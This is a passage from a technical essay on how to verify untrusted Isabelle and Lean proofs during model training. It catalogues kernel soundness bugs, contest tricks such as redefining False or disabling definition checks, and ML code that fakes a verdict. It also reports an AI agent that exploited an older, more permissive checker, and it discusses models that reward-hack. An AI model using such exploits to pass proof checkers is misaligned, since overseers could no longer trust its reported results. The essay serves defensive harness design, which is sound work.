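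Weisberger's example is the more likely problem in training because it requires only an ordinary mistake in a proof and a harness that stops reading too soon. It doesn't require ML or knowledge of Isabelle's internals.

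## Inconsistent definitions and the record of kernel bugs

A ban on ML code would have stopped Lammich's circular proof, but in some past versions of Isabelle and HOL, a file could prove False using only ordinary definitions.

Isabelle stores a definition as an axiom, without proof. This is harmless if the definition only names something that already exists. But suppose Isabelle let a user define a truth value c as "not c". Neither True nor False satisfies c = ¬c, so a few correct kernel steps would derive False from this axiom, and then any statement from False. No oracle would run, so `thm_oracles` would print an empty list. An experimenter must therefore trust the code that accepts or rejects definitions as much as the inference rules.

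### Conditions on a definition

HOL4 and HOL Light create a constant and define it in one step, so the right-hand side of the definition can mention only constants that already exist. This rules out c = ¬c. The right-hand side also can't contain a free variable. If a user could define c = x, substituting 0 and then 1 for x would give c = 0 and c = 1, and therefore 0 = 1.

Type variables need a similar rule. A type variable such as α stands for any type, as in "list of α". Suppose a user defines a truth value c as "any two values of type α are equal". This is true if α is `unit`, which has one value, and false if α is the natural numbers. But c is a single truth value whose type doesn't contain α, so it would have to be both true and false. The HOL systems therefore reject a definition if the right-hand side contains a type variable that the new constant's type lacks. An early version of HOL88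 didn't check this.

To define a new type, the user picks out a set of existing values, and the prover creates a type with one member for each value. Higher-order logic assumes that every type has at least one member, so the user first has to prove that the set isn't empty.

### Circular overloading

Isabelle also supports overloading, which lets one symbol have different definitions for different types. For example, 0 can be a natural number, a real number or a pair of zeros. Users declare the symbol once and can define it for each type later, so a definition can mention a constant that isn't defined yet.

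Isabelle can't simply forbid a constant from appearing in its own definition, because many useful definitions have this form. For example, the zero for pairs is defined as (0, 0), where each 0 inside the brackets has a simpler type.

In 2005 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted circular definitions that used overloading. In the simplest case, one definition makes the constant c equal to d, and another makes d equal to ¬c. Neither definition mentions the constant it defines, but together they imply c = ¬c. Obua developed a check that follows dependencies from one definition to the next, and described the theory in *Checking Conservativity of Overloaded Definitions in Higher-Order Logic* (2006).

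The check draws an arrow from each constant to everything its definition uses. For the zero of pairs, it would draw these:

```
0 for pairs of α and β   →   0 for α
0 for pairs of α and β   →   0 for β
```

The arrows also apply to every special case. The zero for pairs of natural numbers depends on the zero for natural numbers, and the chain stops there. Isabelle requires every such chain to stop. If a constant for α depended on the same constant for lists of α, the chain would continue to lists of lists and so on forever without returning to its starting point, so Isabelle has to reject that definition too. Two definitions of the same constant also can't cover the same type, since they might disagree.

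No program can decide for every set of overloaded definitions whether all the chains stop. Isabelle therefore restricts the form of the definitions it accepts, so that its check always gives an answer.

### A type and a constant that depend on each other

Obua's check followed dependencies through constants but not through types. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found that this left another way to write a circular definition, which they described in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015).

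In one example, a user declares a truth value c without defining it, then defines a type T whose members are True and c. T has one member if c is true and two if c is false. The user then defines c as the statement that T has more than one member. This makes c true exactly when c is false, which is a contradiction.

```
T  →  c     the members of T are True and c
c  →  T     the definition of c counts the members of T
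```

Isabelle didn't detect the circular definition because it didn't record that the type T depends on the constant c. Kunčar and Popescu proposed recording dependencies for types as well as constants, and supplied code to do it.

The developers took some time to adopt this. In a mailing-list exchange with Makarius, Nipkow complained that the solution had been available for a year and that certification agencies were now worried. He wrote, "This is a pressing issue and it is not rocket science". Makarius wanted to move past a dispute between an "Inconsistency Club" and a "Consistency Club". Isabelle2016 introduced the extended check and required users to add the word `overloaded` to any type definition that depends on an overloaded constant not yet defined.

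Some people compared the fault to known tricks that use a prover's host language. Kubota rejected the comparison because authors know when they use such a trick and readers can easily find it in the file, whereas this was a flaw in the logic itself. The distinction matters for training because an experimenter can forbid ML code and still accept most useful theories, but can hardly verify programs without definitions. On Isabelle2015, a model could have used this circle to prove any target in a file with no ML, no `sorry`, no oracle tag and no axioms except definitions. Nobody seems to have reported a model doing so, and most machine-learning work on Isabelle began after the repair.

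Kunčar and Popescu also proved that the repaired system is consistent. Such proofs usually build a model, a mathematical structure in which every axiom is true and False isn't. The standard models for higher-order logic interpret a type as a set, and a constant that works for all types as a rule that assigns a value to each set. With overloading, two types can correspond to the same set and still have different definitions of 0, so no such rule can interpret 0.

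Their model therefore interprets only specific types, such as lists of natural numbers, and only the versions of constants for those types. A statement about all α becomes a statement about all these specific types. Since every dependency chain ends, they can interpret the items at the ends first and then work backwards. Each definition then uses only items that already have a meaning, so they can always make it true in the model.

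Johannes Åman Pohjola and Arve Gengelbach later used HOL4 to check a consistency proof for higher-order logic with overloading. These proofs concern the rules for definitions, so a bug in Isabelle's implementation of the check could still allow circular definitions.

### AI searches for kernel bugs

For decades, people found kernel bugs mainly by accident or out of curiosity. In 2026 AI-assisted searches found seven in Rocq and several in Lean.

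Most of the Lean bugs with published details require a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean while it processes a file, much as ML code runs inside Isabelle. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found such a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. A metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The developers didn't consider this a new danger, because a hostile metaprogram in the same process already had more direct ways to do it. The bug didn't affect Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator runs the submission in a sandbox, exports the resulting statements and proofs as plain data, and compares the statements with a trusted copy.

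The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 kernel changes for the August release. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five bugs also affected people who used Comparator without a second checker.

In September, Trail of Bits published another flaw, which GPT-5.6 had helped them find during a code review experiment. It was in Lean's low-level function for extracting a substring, so it wasn't a kernel bug. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 had it.

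It is unclear whether models found any of these bugs because cheating earned a reward. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), by Max and Thomas, two specialists in formal methods, raises this question about bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers. OpenAI may have searched for all of them deliberately, or it may have noticed some when a model exploited them during training, which would make those bugs actual reward exploits.

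Nobody seems to have published a similar AI search of Isabelle, HOL4 or HOL Light. Makarius mentions "minor" improvements to "kernel integrity" in a September 2026 release candidate of Isabelle but gives no reason for them, so there is no basis for attributing them to AI. Bernstein (2026) says HOL Light has survived particularly intense audits. This is reassuring, but the published bug counts don't allow a fair comparison between the provers, because Lean has attracted far more attention from AI companies and people find more bugs where they look harder.

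The known faults do differ in what a file needs to exploit them:

| Fault | Prover | What the file needed |
|---|---|---|
| extra type variable in a definition | early HOL88 | an ordinary definition |
| circle of overloaded constants | Isabelle, found in 2005 | ordinary definitions |
| circle through a type | Isabelle before Isabelle2016 | ordinary definitions |
| theorem that justified its own promise | Isabelle, found in 2016 | ML code |
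| loose variable in a hidden definition | Lean before 4.32.1 | a metaprogram |
| unchecked part of a type declaration | Lean before 4.32.2 | a metaprogram |

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The last entry in the table is the bug behind the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026. The proof contained no `sorry`, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) points out that Lean's list of axioms for it was empty. The checks that catch placeholders and compiled code therefore could not flag it.

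Lean's developers explained the bug in a postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug involved nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel rewrites the declaration of such a type as a simpler one. If a type had a parameter that none of its data used, the rewriting removed that parameter before the kernel had checked it, so a declaration could hide a badly typed expression there.

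A user can't trigger the bug by typing the declaration into a file, because the part of Lean that reads the text checks the parameter and reports an error. But a metaprogram can bypass this step and send the declaration straight to the kernel.

Kumar's proof also passed Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean had skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one part of a larger value.

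Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it a week before Kiran Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar, who had used AI to help produce the proof, thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

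According to Max and Thomas, Kumar found the bug and used the proof to help launch a company that builds on Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. They also say that anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat. This was therefore not a case of a model deceiving its user.

Max and Thomas disagree about whether this will remain true. They bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny before somebody finds a flaw. Max expects it to, because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, expects reviewers to find the flaw sooner. Kumar's malformed declaration, for example, causes an error if somebody prints it as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean.

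During training, people rarely have 48 hours to examine a proof before the model is rewarded. Even if Thomas wins the bet, a model could use a similar exploit to earn many rewards before anyone reads one of the proofs.

### Small kernels and independent checkers

Paulson concludes from the Collatz case that kernels should leave recursive data types to outside code, as the HOL systems do, and that provers shouldn't store proofs. He adds that similar kernel features caused several soundness bugs in Rocq.

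Lean's postmortem supports him on the first point. The faulty code processed the kind of declaration that never reaches Isabelle's kernel. If Isabelle's data type package made the same mistake, it would normally fail to prove something it needed, and the user would get an error.

But the HOL approach still relies on the rules for basic definitions. The faults in HOL88 and Isabelle were in those rules, which overloading made harder to get right. Paulson is right that tools built on top of definitions can't introduce a contradiction, provided the prover handles the definitions correctly.

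His objection to stored proofs is less convincing. He compares keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work. He says he doesn't know of any case in which an independent checker detected an error that had passed a prover's kernel.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, defends independent checkers. Brossard reports that de Moura expects more attacks like Kumar's because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". According to Lean's postmortem, a second checker still works, since Kumar needed a separate bug in each program. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, recommends using the latest versions of both Lean and Nanoda.

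The current version of Nanoda should have rejected Kumar's proof even before Lean's developers knew about the bug in their kernel, which would have been the example Paulson was missing. Isabelle also has a near example. Its tool for replaying stored proofs rejected Lammich's circular proof in 2016, but only after Lammich had revealed the trick.

A second checker makes an attack harder, and how much harder depends on how different the two programs are. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's treatment of these data types. Nanoda had a different bug, but Kumar could still combine the two bugs. If a model is rewarded only when both checkers accept, such a combination would still earn the reward, and a long training run gives the model many attempts to find one.

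Research groups make prover bugs easier to exploit if they keep the same version of a prover for a whole project. Bug reports are public, and a model may learn about a repaired bug from its training data while the training program still uses the version that has it. The simplest precaution is to periodically recheck the accepted proofs with the latest releases of the prover and the second checker.

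Paulson also attributes large kernels to stored proofs, because the provers that rely on stored proofs are the ones that build data types into the kernel. Isabelle is a counterexample, since it can store proofs but has no data types built into its kernel. The code for storing proofs did contribute to Isabelle's 2016 fault, so Paulson has reason to think it adds some risk.

### Stored proofs in Isabelle

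Isabelle stores a proof as a proof term, an expression that records which rules the kernel used. The proof of "A implies A" is short:

```
kernel rule                result        proof term
assumption                 A ⊢ A         h
implication introduction   ⊢ A ⟹ A      λh : A. h
```

The letter h stands for a proof of A. The final term is a function that takes a proof of A and returns the same proof, which is all that "A implies A" requires. Using an implication corresponds to applying a function, so if f proves A ⟹ B and a proves A, then f a proves B. A checker can calculate which statement the term proves and compare it with the target.

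A proof that takes one line in a theory file may have a huge proof term, because the simplifier can use thousands of kernel steps. Storing the proof of every attempt during training would therefore take a lot of time and memory. Experimenters can avoid most of this by storing and rechecking only the proofs that Isabelle has already accepted. If Isabelle accepts one attempt in 100, and the second check takes ten times as long as an ordinary attempt, rechecking adds only about 10% to the total checking time. Experimenters also have to either trust the library's theorems or build the library with stored proofs once per release.

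The checker that Roßkopf and Nipkow proved correct could perform the second check, though slowly. If it accepts a proof term, their correctness proof guarantees that the theorem follows from the theory's axioms by the rules of Pure, Isabelle's framework logic. The checker would therefore catch a kernel that applied one of these rules wrongly.

The checker would not catch a circular definition, because it takes the axioms as given, including the definitions. A proof of False from Kunčar and Popescu's example would pass, since each step follows from the definitions. Experimenters who also want an independent check of the definitions would need a second program to trace the dependencies between the model's constants and types.

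The checker also isn't fully independent of Isabelle, because Roßkopf and Nipkow proved it correct in Isabelle and produced its code with Isabelle's code generator. A kernel bug could in principle have let them prove a faulty checker correct. This is unlikely, because they would have had to make a mistake in the checker and also trigger a kernel bug that hid it. A model trained against the kernel, by contrast, may find a kernel bug because exploiting it earns a reward. Its proof would still fail the checker unless the checker had a flaw that accepted the same proof.

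## A proving contest that had to check untrusted Isabelle files

People who write Isabelle files usually want correct proofs, so they gain nothing from a fault in the prover, but contestants can gain points from one. In 2018 Maximilian Haslbeck and Simon Wimmer, in Munich, built a website called Proving for Fun that marks Isabelle proofs automatically. They point out in *Competitive Proving for Fun* (2019) that contestants are meant to find a proof but score by getting the proof assistant to accept a file. A model trained with a proof assistant as its checker is also rewarded for getting a file accepted.

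The contest list on Proving for Fun includes homework for a university course every winter from 2018/19 to 2024/25, and two exams. Researchers also competed on the site at a workshop called Proof Ground in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The announcement for Proof Ground (2019) describes teams of up to two people working on about five problems in two hours.

### Three files for one task

The site explains its layout with a tiny task about "uno", the Spanish word for 1. Here is a similar task about "dos", the word for 2, with the proof filled in:

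```
theory Defs
  imports Main
begin
definition "dos = 2"
end

theory Submission
  imports Defs
begin
lemma dos_is_two: "dos = 2"
  by (simp add: dos_def)
end

theory Check
  imports Submission
begin
theorem "dos = 2"
  by (rule Submission.dos_is_two)
end
```

The organisers write Defs and Check, and contestants upload only Submission. Proving for Fun's *Hello World*, a tutorial task, warns contestants not to change their own copies of Defs and Check, because the server may then give a different result.

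Check states the goal again and proves it with the contestant's theorem. The `rule` method matches `Submission.dos_is_two` against the restated goal, and Isabelle reports an error if they don't match or if anything remains to be proved. If the contestant leaves out the lemma, Isabelle can't find the name. A lemma proved only for natural numbers doesn't match, because "dos = 2" in Check is about every type that has a 2. A lemma with an extra assumption also fails, since `rule` turns the assumption into a new subgoal that Check doesn't prove. A more general lemma passes because it implies the target.

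### How the first contestants cheated

The first version of the site ran on DOMjudge, a system for programming contests. It loaded the three files in order and counted the task as solved if Isabelle reported no error. Haslbeck and Wimmer tested it on their colleagues in the Munich Isabelle group, who solved the problems within minutes and also got the system to accept proofs of False.

The simplest trick was to define a new constant, also called False, as True. Isabelle keeps the two constants apart internally, but Check came after the submission, so the word "False" in Check referred to the new one. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, since the contestant had proved a true statement. Other contestants got the same effect by changing the notation or by adding coercions, which are conversions that Isabelle inserts automatically between types.

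A more sophisticated trick defined a type and a constant in terms of each other, a circularity that Kunčar and Popescu had published in 2015. Isabelle had checked for such circular definitions since 2016, but the contestant's file turned the check off. Someone else told the code generator to translate False as True and then proved False by running the compiled code. An oracle query would have exposed only this last trick, because the renamed constant and the circular definition involve no oracle.

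Haslbeck and Wimmer thank Peter Lammich, Manuel Eberl and Fabian Immler for their "creative ways of abusing our system". According to *Solutions to Proof Ground 2019*, Lammich and Eberl later won that contest by solving every task. Skilled provers can evidently also be good at finding loopholes, which is a reason to expect more exploits as models get better at proving.

### Reading the goal in a saved context

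Haslbeck and Wimmer responded to the circular definition and the false translation by blacklisting commands that can add axioms, interfere with Isabelle's ML environment, or change the code generator's settings.

Contestants need definitions for honest proofs, so a blacklist is a poor defence against the renamed constant. The organisers now end Defs with a new command, `save test theory`, which stores Isabelle's record of the constants and types that exist at that point. In Check, they replace `theorem` with another new command, `test`, which reads the goal using that record. "False" in the goal then means the standard False, whatever the contestant has defined since, and the contestant's theorem no longer matches the goal.

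| The submission | Check with `theorem` | Check with `test` |
|---|---|---|
| omits the named lemma | rejects | rejects |
| proves a weaker lemma under that name | rejects | rejects |
| gives a word in the goal a new meaning | may accept | rejects |
| declares the goal as an axiom | accepts | accepts |
| proves the goal with `sorry` | depends on the settings | depends on the settings |

The saved record doesn't help if the organisers declare a constant in Defs and forget to define it. Isabelle lets a later file supply the definition, so a contestant could choose one that makes the goal trivial. The record is also stored in the memory of the process that runs the submission, so ML code in the submission might be able to change it. This defence therefore depends on the blacklist.

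### The second prototype

DOMjudge is designed to compile a program and run it on test cases, and its sandbox didn't suit Isabelle. Haslbeck and Wimmer therefore wrote their own website and connected it to the Isabelle server. They run the server inside firejail, a Linux program that restricts what another program can access. Others added support for Coq, Lean and HOL4.

The site's rules forbid proof holes such as `sorry` and extra axioms such as those from `axiomatization`, and checking must finish in under ten seconds. However, for tasks with several theorems, the second prototype gives points for each theorem that depends on neither `sorry` nor any other oracle, so a file that contains a `sorry` can still earn points.

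Haslbeck and Wimmer considered deducting points for each `sorry` but rejected the idea, because a contestant might have used it to skip a bit of arithmetic or the whole problem. Scoring by theorem avoids this, since anything derived from a skipped lemma inherits its tag and scores no points. An experimenter who wants to give a model partial credit could score by theorem too, provided the experimenter writes the list of theorems.

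### An invitation to prove False

Proving for Fun's *Break the System* invites contestants to fool the site or their favourite proof assistant. In Isabelle, Coq and Lean, they must prove False. In ACL2, a prover based on the programming language Lisp, they must prove that the first element of a list `a` is always `nil`, Lisp's empty list. This is untrue of most lists. Proving for Fun's *[2018-Oct] Break the System* (2018) dates the task to October 2018, the month of the first public contest, but the Lean version must be newer because it uses a library from July 2019.

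Nobody seems to have published the outcome. This is hard to interpret, because a contestant who succeeded may have told only the organisers.

The Check file on the task's page uses an ordinary `lemma` command, and Defs doesn't save a context. The server may add the stronger check itself, but anyone who uses these files as a template for a harness gets the version of the check that accepted a redefined False.

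### Makarius's objection

Haslbeck posted a draft of the paper to the Isabelle mailing list in 2018. In their exchange, Makarius called it interesting but didn't believe that Isabelle could ever check proofs unattended and withstand abuse. Its developers had spent decades assuming "benevolent users that don't shoot themselves in the foot", and he thought it infeasible to change that afterwards. He thought the contest would need a different proof checker, but he didn't know of a suitable one.

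The first trial supports him. The contestants used features such as definitions, notation and code-generator translations, which Isabelle's developers can't remove without hurting honest users.

A harness can, however, refuse files that contain ML, axioms or code-generator settings, which most proofs of a given statement don't need. Makarius's objection is decisive against trusting `isabelle build` on whatever a model writes, but it has less force against a harness that accepts only a small part of the language and rechecks the proofs elsewhere. The checker that Roßkopf and Nipkow proved correct in 2022 is close to what he said was missing, although it is slow. Lean has a tool for checking untrusted proofs, Comparator, which lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses to verify submissions automatically.

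Makarius also said that neither Isabelle's documentation nor its code supported what the draft said about `sorry` and oracle tags. The published paper still describes the tags as more reliable than a search of the text. His objection had some basis, because until he fixed the problem in August 2019, a proof could lose its tag through a type class. A contestant in the first contests might therefore have hidden a `sorry` from the tag check.

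### A theory file is also a program

Isabelle executes a theory file one command at a time, and a command can change how Isabelle reads the rest of the file. Some commands also act outside the logic. For example, the code in an `ML` command can start other programs on the same computer.

Joachim Breitner asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether he could safely check his students' Isabelle homework automatically at the University of Karlsruhe (Breitner, Paulson and colleagues, 2013). Paulson at first saw no possible harm, because Isabelle protects its theorem type, and thought that any student who could do something interesting with Isabelle's ML functions deserved top marks. Makarius replied that this would be very easy, and showed a single line of ML that runs a shell command.

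Paulson then said that a student might be able to erase all of the professor's files, but would need "a pretty clever series of UNIX calls" to make the system accept an unfinished proof. He added that a student who tried this would be lucky to avoid expulsion.

Tjark Weber, another participant, was less confident about the proofs. ML code can intercept the communication between the kernel and the user, so the user may see a false theorem that the kernel never produced. It can also start a program that changes the memory of the running Isabelle process.

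Paulson is probably right that a student is more likely to damage files than to forge a theorem. Training reverses the incentives, because a model gets no reward for erasing files but does get one for a convincing fake. It may not even need to forge a theorem. If the harness accepts a proof whenever a certain line of text appears in Isabelle's output, ML code that prints that line is enough.

Breitner's attempts to make his system safe revealed several smaller problems. When he piped a file into Isabelle, it reported failed proofs but not `sorry` or an unfinished theory. Batch mode reported both. Isabelle's `-S` option at the time was supposed to block ML code, but it had no effect in the command Makarius suggested, so Breitner had to turn the protection on another way. Even with ML blocked, the `export_code` command could overwrite files anywhere on the computer, because it writes generated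 programs to a path specified in the theory. A theory could also import any other theory whose location its author knew. In a training run, the imported theory might be the reference solution or a proof of the same theorem from an earlier attempt.

Breitner wrote a patch to stop Isabelle from opening files for writing. Makarius thought it was futile to control file access from within Isabelle, and recommended `chroot`, a Unix facility that confines a program to one directory. Florian Haftmann suggested a virtual machine that can read only the submitted theories, with a saved copy to restore if anything goes wrong. Running code written by language models raises the same problem. *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?* (Voss, Ullrich and Scoccola, 2025) discusses how to run such code in Lean, and suggests similar tools.

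A sandbox protects everything outside it, but the submitted code can still tamper with a verdict that Isabelle produces inside it. An experimenter who allows submissions to contain ML code therefore still has to recheck the proof in a separate process.

### The Archive's rules and its linter

The Archive of Formal Proofs also takes files from anyone. Eberl, in *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, explains that the archive builds each submission in a sandbox before the editors see it. An editor then reviews it, which takes from a few days to several weeks. Editors expect authors to have formalised what they claim, but Eberl says the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee this. An editor might therefore miss a subtly wrong definition.

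Most of the Archive's rules are about maintenance, because its volunteers have to keep all the entries working with new Isabelle releases. For example, entries may not use variable names that Isabelle generated, since these may change. In the thread that Rodríguez Caballero started, Dominique Unruh recalls that the Archive banned `smt` until October 2017 because outside solvers might stop working. The Archive's time limits come in steps of five minutes, while the contest allows ten seconds in total.

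*A Linter for Isabelle* (Megdiche, Huch and Stevens, 2022) reports that the linter found 1,595 rule violations in the whole Archive of Formal Proofs. Of these, 1,010 were unnamed lemmas with global effects and 467 were careless uses of tools that search for counterexamples. Only one, a use of `smt_oracle`, could have let in an unproved theorem.

Two of the linter's other checks are more useful for a harness. *Development of a Linter for Isabelle* (Megdiche, 2021) describes one that finds `sorry` and `oops` and another that finds `axiomatization` with stated axioms. Neither was in the group of checks for Archive submissions, so an experimenter has to turn them on separately.

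The linter parses commands but not formulas, and a theory can add syntax that the linter doesn't recognise. It also runs too late to stop hostile code, because it works on files that Isabelle has already processed, and any ML in a file runs during that processing. On one Archive entry of 11,058 lines, the whole run took two and a half minutes, of which the linter itself took about one second.

### An acceptance procedure

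A harness that receives whole theory files from a model can combine these checks in the following order.

1. Accept only the Submission file. The harness supplies Defs, Check, the ROOT file and Isabelle itself from copies that the model can't change. This stops the model from editing the target or the build settings, and from choosing a weaker checker. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*, describes an experiment in which four AI agents competed for bounties on theorems in another proof assistant, Megalodon. One agent found an older, more permissive version of the checker and exploited it.

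2. Filter the text before Isabelle runs. The harness compares the file's commands, proof methods, attributes and imports with a list of permitted ones. This catches ML code, new axioms, code-generator translations, changed options and imports of other people's solutions. A list of permitted items is safer here than a blacklist, which is never complete.

3. Start Isabelle in a fresh sandbox, with no network and a read-only library, and delete the sandbox afterwards. If harmful code gets through the filter, it can't damage the experimenter's files or leave anything behind for the next attempt.

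4. Run a batch build of all three theories with a time limit, and require an exit status of zero. This catches failed proofs and, except in Isabelle2025-1, `sorry`. Timeouts and interruptions count as failures, so a circular proof that hangs the build earns nothing.

5. Have Check read the target in the context saved at the end of Defs and prove it with the model's named theorem. This catches a missing theorem, a weaker one, and a word or symbol with a changed meaning.

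6. List the oracles behind the theorem in Check, and compare the theory's axioms with those in Defs, allowing only new definitions. This catches a `sorry` that the build let through, a solver's answer that Isabelle never replayed, and an axiom that the filter missed.

7. Recheck the accepted proofs before training on them. A separate checker can replay the stored proofs in a process that has never run the submission, which catches faulty kernel steps and tampering by ML code. A second build with the latest Isabelle release catches faults that the developers have repaired since, including faults in the rules for definitions.

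8. Have a person read a sample of the proofs, along with any result that seems too good. Only a reader can catch a mistake in Defs or in the target, because the other steps take both as given. Paulson, in *AI and Isabelle*, describes porting a theorem about fair games from Lean to Isabelle fully automatically, in a matter of hours, and adds that he has "no idea whether it is correct". He wants people to inspect machine-written proofs and make them readable, partly because a model might exploit a soundness bug.

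## How Isabelle research systems decide that a model has succeeded

Published Isabelle systems mostly use a shorter test than the eight steps above. They run a model's proof in an interactive session and count it as a success if it finishes without errors. Some also reject any text that contains `sorry` or `oops`. Their designers wanted to measure how well models prove theorems and had little reason to expect cheating. The short test is reasonable for a model that never trains on its own successes, but risky otherwise.

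### One proof in PISA

Much of the earlier work used PISA, which Albert Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The project's page, *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, describes an environment similar to a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that reads a command, runs it, reports the result and waits for the next one. PISA, which builds on Dominique Unruh's scala-isabelle library, lets a Python script control a running Isabelle session in this way. Researchers also use the name PISA for a benchmark of about 3,000 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs.

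Suppose a harness takes the first four lines below from a benchmark, and the model writes the rest:

```
theorem twice_square:
  fixes x :: real
  assumes "x = 3"
  shows "2 * x^2 = 18"
proof -
  have "x^2 = 9" using assms by simp
  then show ?thesis by simp
qed
```

In *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a parser splits such a text into steps, and PISA runs them one at a time. After each step, the harness can read the current goals, the available facts, Isabelle's mode, and the `error` and `finish` flags. In "prove" mode, Isabelle is waiting for a proof of the latest claim. In "state" mode, it is ready for another claim or the end of the block, and in "chain" mode it is about to pass a fact to the next claim.

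```
step                    mode afterwards    finish
theorem ... shows ...   prove              no
proof -                 state              no
have "x^2 = 9"          prove              no
using assms             prove              no
by simp                 state              no
then                    chain              no
show ?thesis            prove              no
by simp                 state              no
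qed                     proof over         yes
```

Each step has a 10-second limit, and calls to Sledgehammer have a longer one. If a step fails or runs out of time, PISA sets `error`, and the harness can give up or try to repair the proof. If `finish` is true at the end, the text counts as a proof under Liu and colleagues' definition. The model can't weaken the theorem because the harness supplies the statement.

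However, `finish` can also be true for a proof with gaps. ProofAug relies on this when it replaces a failed step with `sorry`, continues, and keeps the resulting outline if `finish` is true at the end. PISA therefore accepts `sorry`, as interactive sessions normally do, and a harness that checked only the two flags would reward a model for writing `sorry` after every theorem.

### Fixed statements and whole files

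*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) counts a proof as valid if and only if it contains neither `sorry` nor `oops` and Isabelle can verify the given statement with it. In PISA, the word check guards against skipped proofs, as Isabelle's default settings do in a batch build. Because it looks only for those two words, it misses proofs that depend on other oracles.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) uses the same rule but lets its model write the whole source file, including the imports, any definitions and lemmas, and the main theorem. The model can therefore break a hard problem into lemmas and prove them first. The rule requires Isabelle to verify code that contains the original statement.

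A file can contain the original statement word for word and still prove something else, as Proving for Fun contestants showed by redefining False. LEGO-Prover's rule would not have stopped its model from doing something like this. Nobody has reported that it did, and the model was a general-purpose chatbot solving school competition problems, with no training that would encourage this.

### Newer environments

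In *IsaMini* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues asked researchers why they had moved from Isabelle to Lean. The two main complaints were that Isabelle had no REPL that could run many proofs at once for machine learning, and that its proof language was hard for models to learn. Xu and colleagues responded with a new REPL for computer clusters and a smaller proof language called MiniLang.

In MiniLang, the command `HAVE` states an intermediate claim. Only `END` and `NEXT` can close a goal, and they do so by calling an improved version of Sledgehammer. If a tactic solves a goal, MiniLang leaves the trivial goal `True` in its place, which the model must still close explicitly. A proof succeeds only when a final `END` closes the main goal. This rule is stricter than requiring only that no goals remain, but it has a drawback. In a test without Sledgehammer, 37.4% of failed proofs had stopped with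 subgoals still open.

Xu and colleagues argue that MiniLang adds no new threat to soundness compared with Isabelle's usual language, because its commands ultimately call Isabelle's existing kernel operations and solver interfaces. This is right about the kernel, but a harness still may not be able to trust every MiniLang proof, because the language keeps two commands for compatibility that can do much more than ordinary proof steps. `APPLY` runs arbitrary tactics, which presumably include the `tactic` method and its ML code. `CONFIG` changes Isabelle's attributes, and users can turn on `smt_oracle` through an attribute. An experimenter who trains a model with MiniLang could probably remove both commands without losing much, since `APPLY` makes up only 6.7% of the commands in the translated training data.

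The seL4 operating system kernel is a harder test than competition mathematics. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system for its proofs and another new REPL. A small language model suggests 128 next steps for each of up to five proof states. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries to repair it, for example by replacing a lemma name that doesn't exist with the most similar one that does. It discards false goals using two of Isabelle's counterexample finders, QuickCheck and Nitpick. The search ends when it reaches a state with no subgoals. If it runs out of time first, Sledgehammer tries the 16 most promising states.

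Isabelle creates a theorem when a closing command such as `done` ends the proof and checks that the result matches the original statement. Until then, a state with no subgoals isn't quite a theorem. The difference rarely matters for ordinary tactics, but Kappelmann's misbehaving tactic showed that a proof can look complete and still fail a later comparison. The search algorithm also doesn't check for `sorry`, so the program that runs the steps has to reject it.

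The REPL by He and colleagues can copy and restore proof states, and it stores results to avoid rerunning unrelated proofs. Such reuse is almost unavoidable for seL4, where a single step in one part of the project takes more than a minute. But a fault in a stored state could affect every proof that starts from it, which makes a fresh build at the end more valuable.

| System | Isabelle version | Success event | Forbidden words | Target statement | Oracle check | Fresh final build |
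|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | 2021 | Isabelle verifies the statement | `sorry`, `oops` | fixed | not in its rule | not in its rule |
| LEGO-Prover | 2022 in a later rerun | Isabelle verifies code containing the statement | `sorry`, `oops` | fixed text in a file the model writes | not in its rule | not in its rule |
| ProofAug | 2022 | `finish` is true and automation has filled the gaps | not stated | fixed | not stated | proofs checked again, method not stated |
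| MiniLang | 2024 | the proof passes Isabelle's check | not stated | fixed | not stated | not stated |
| He and colleagues | newer versions than PISA supports | no subgoals left | none in its search algorithm | fixed | none in its search algorithm | none in its search algorithm |

The missing oracle checks affect real proofs because several of these systems use `eval`, which trusts compiled code. Draft, Sketch, and Prove includes `eval` among the 11 standard methods it tries before Sledgehammer, and ProofAug includes it too. To show that a model can make an easy problem harder than it is, Liu and colleagues give an example in which `eval` immediately proves that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12, while a formal version of the textbook argument fails. A successful proof printed in *LEGO-Prover*, for a 2008 competition problem about a long product of fractions, also uses `eval`.

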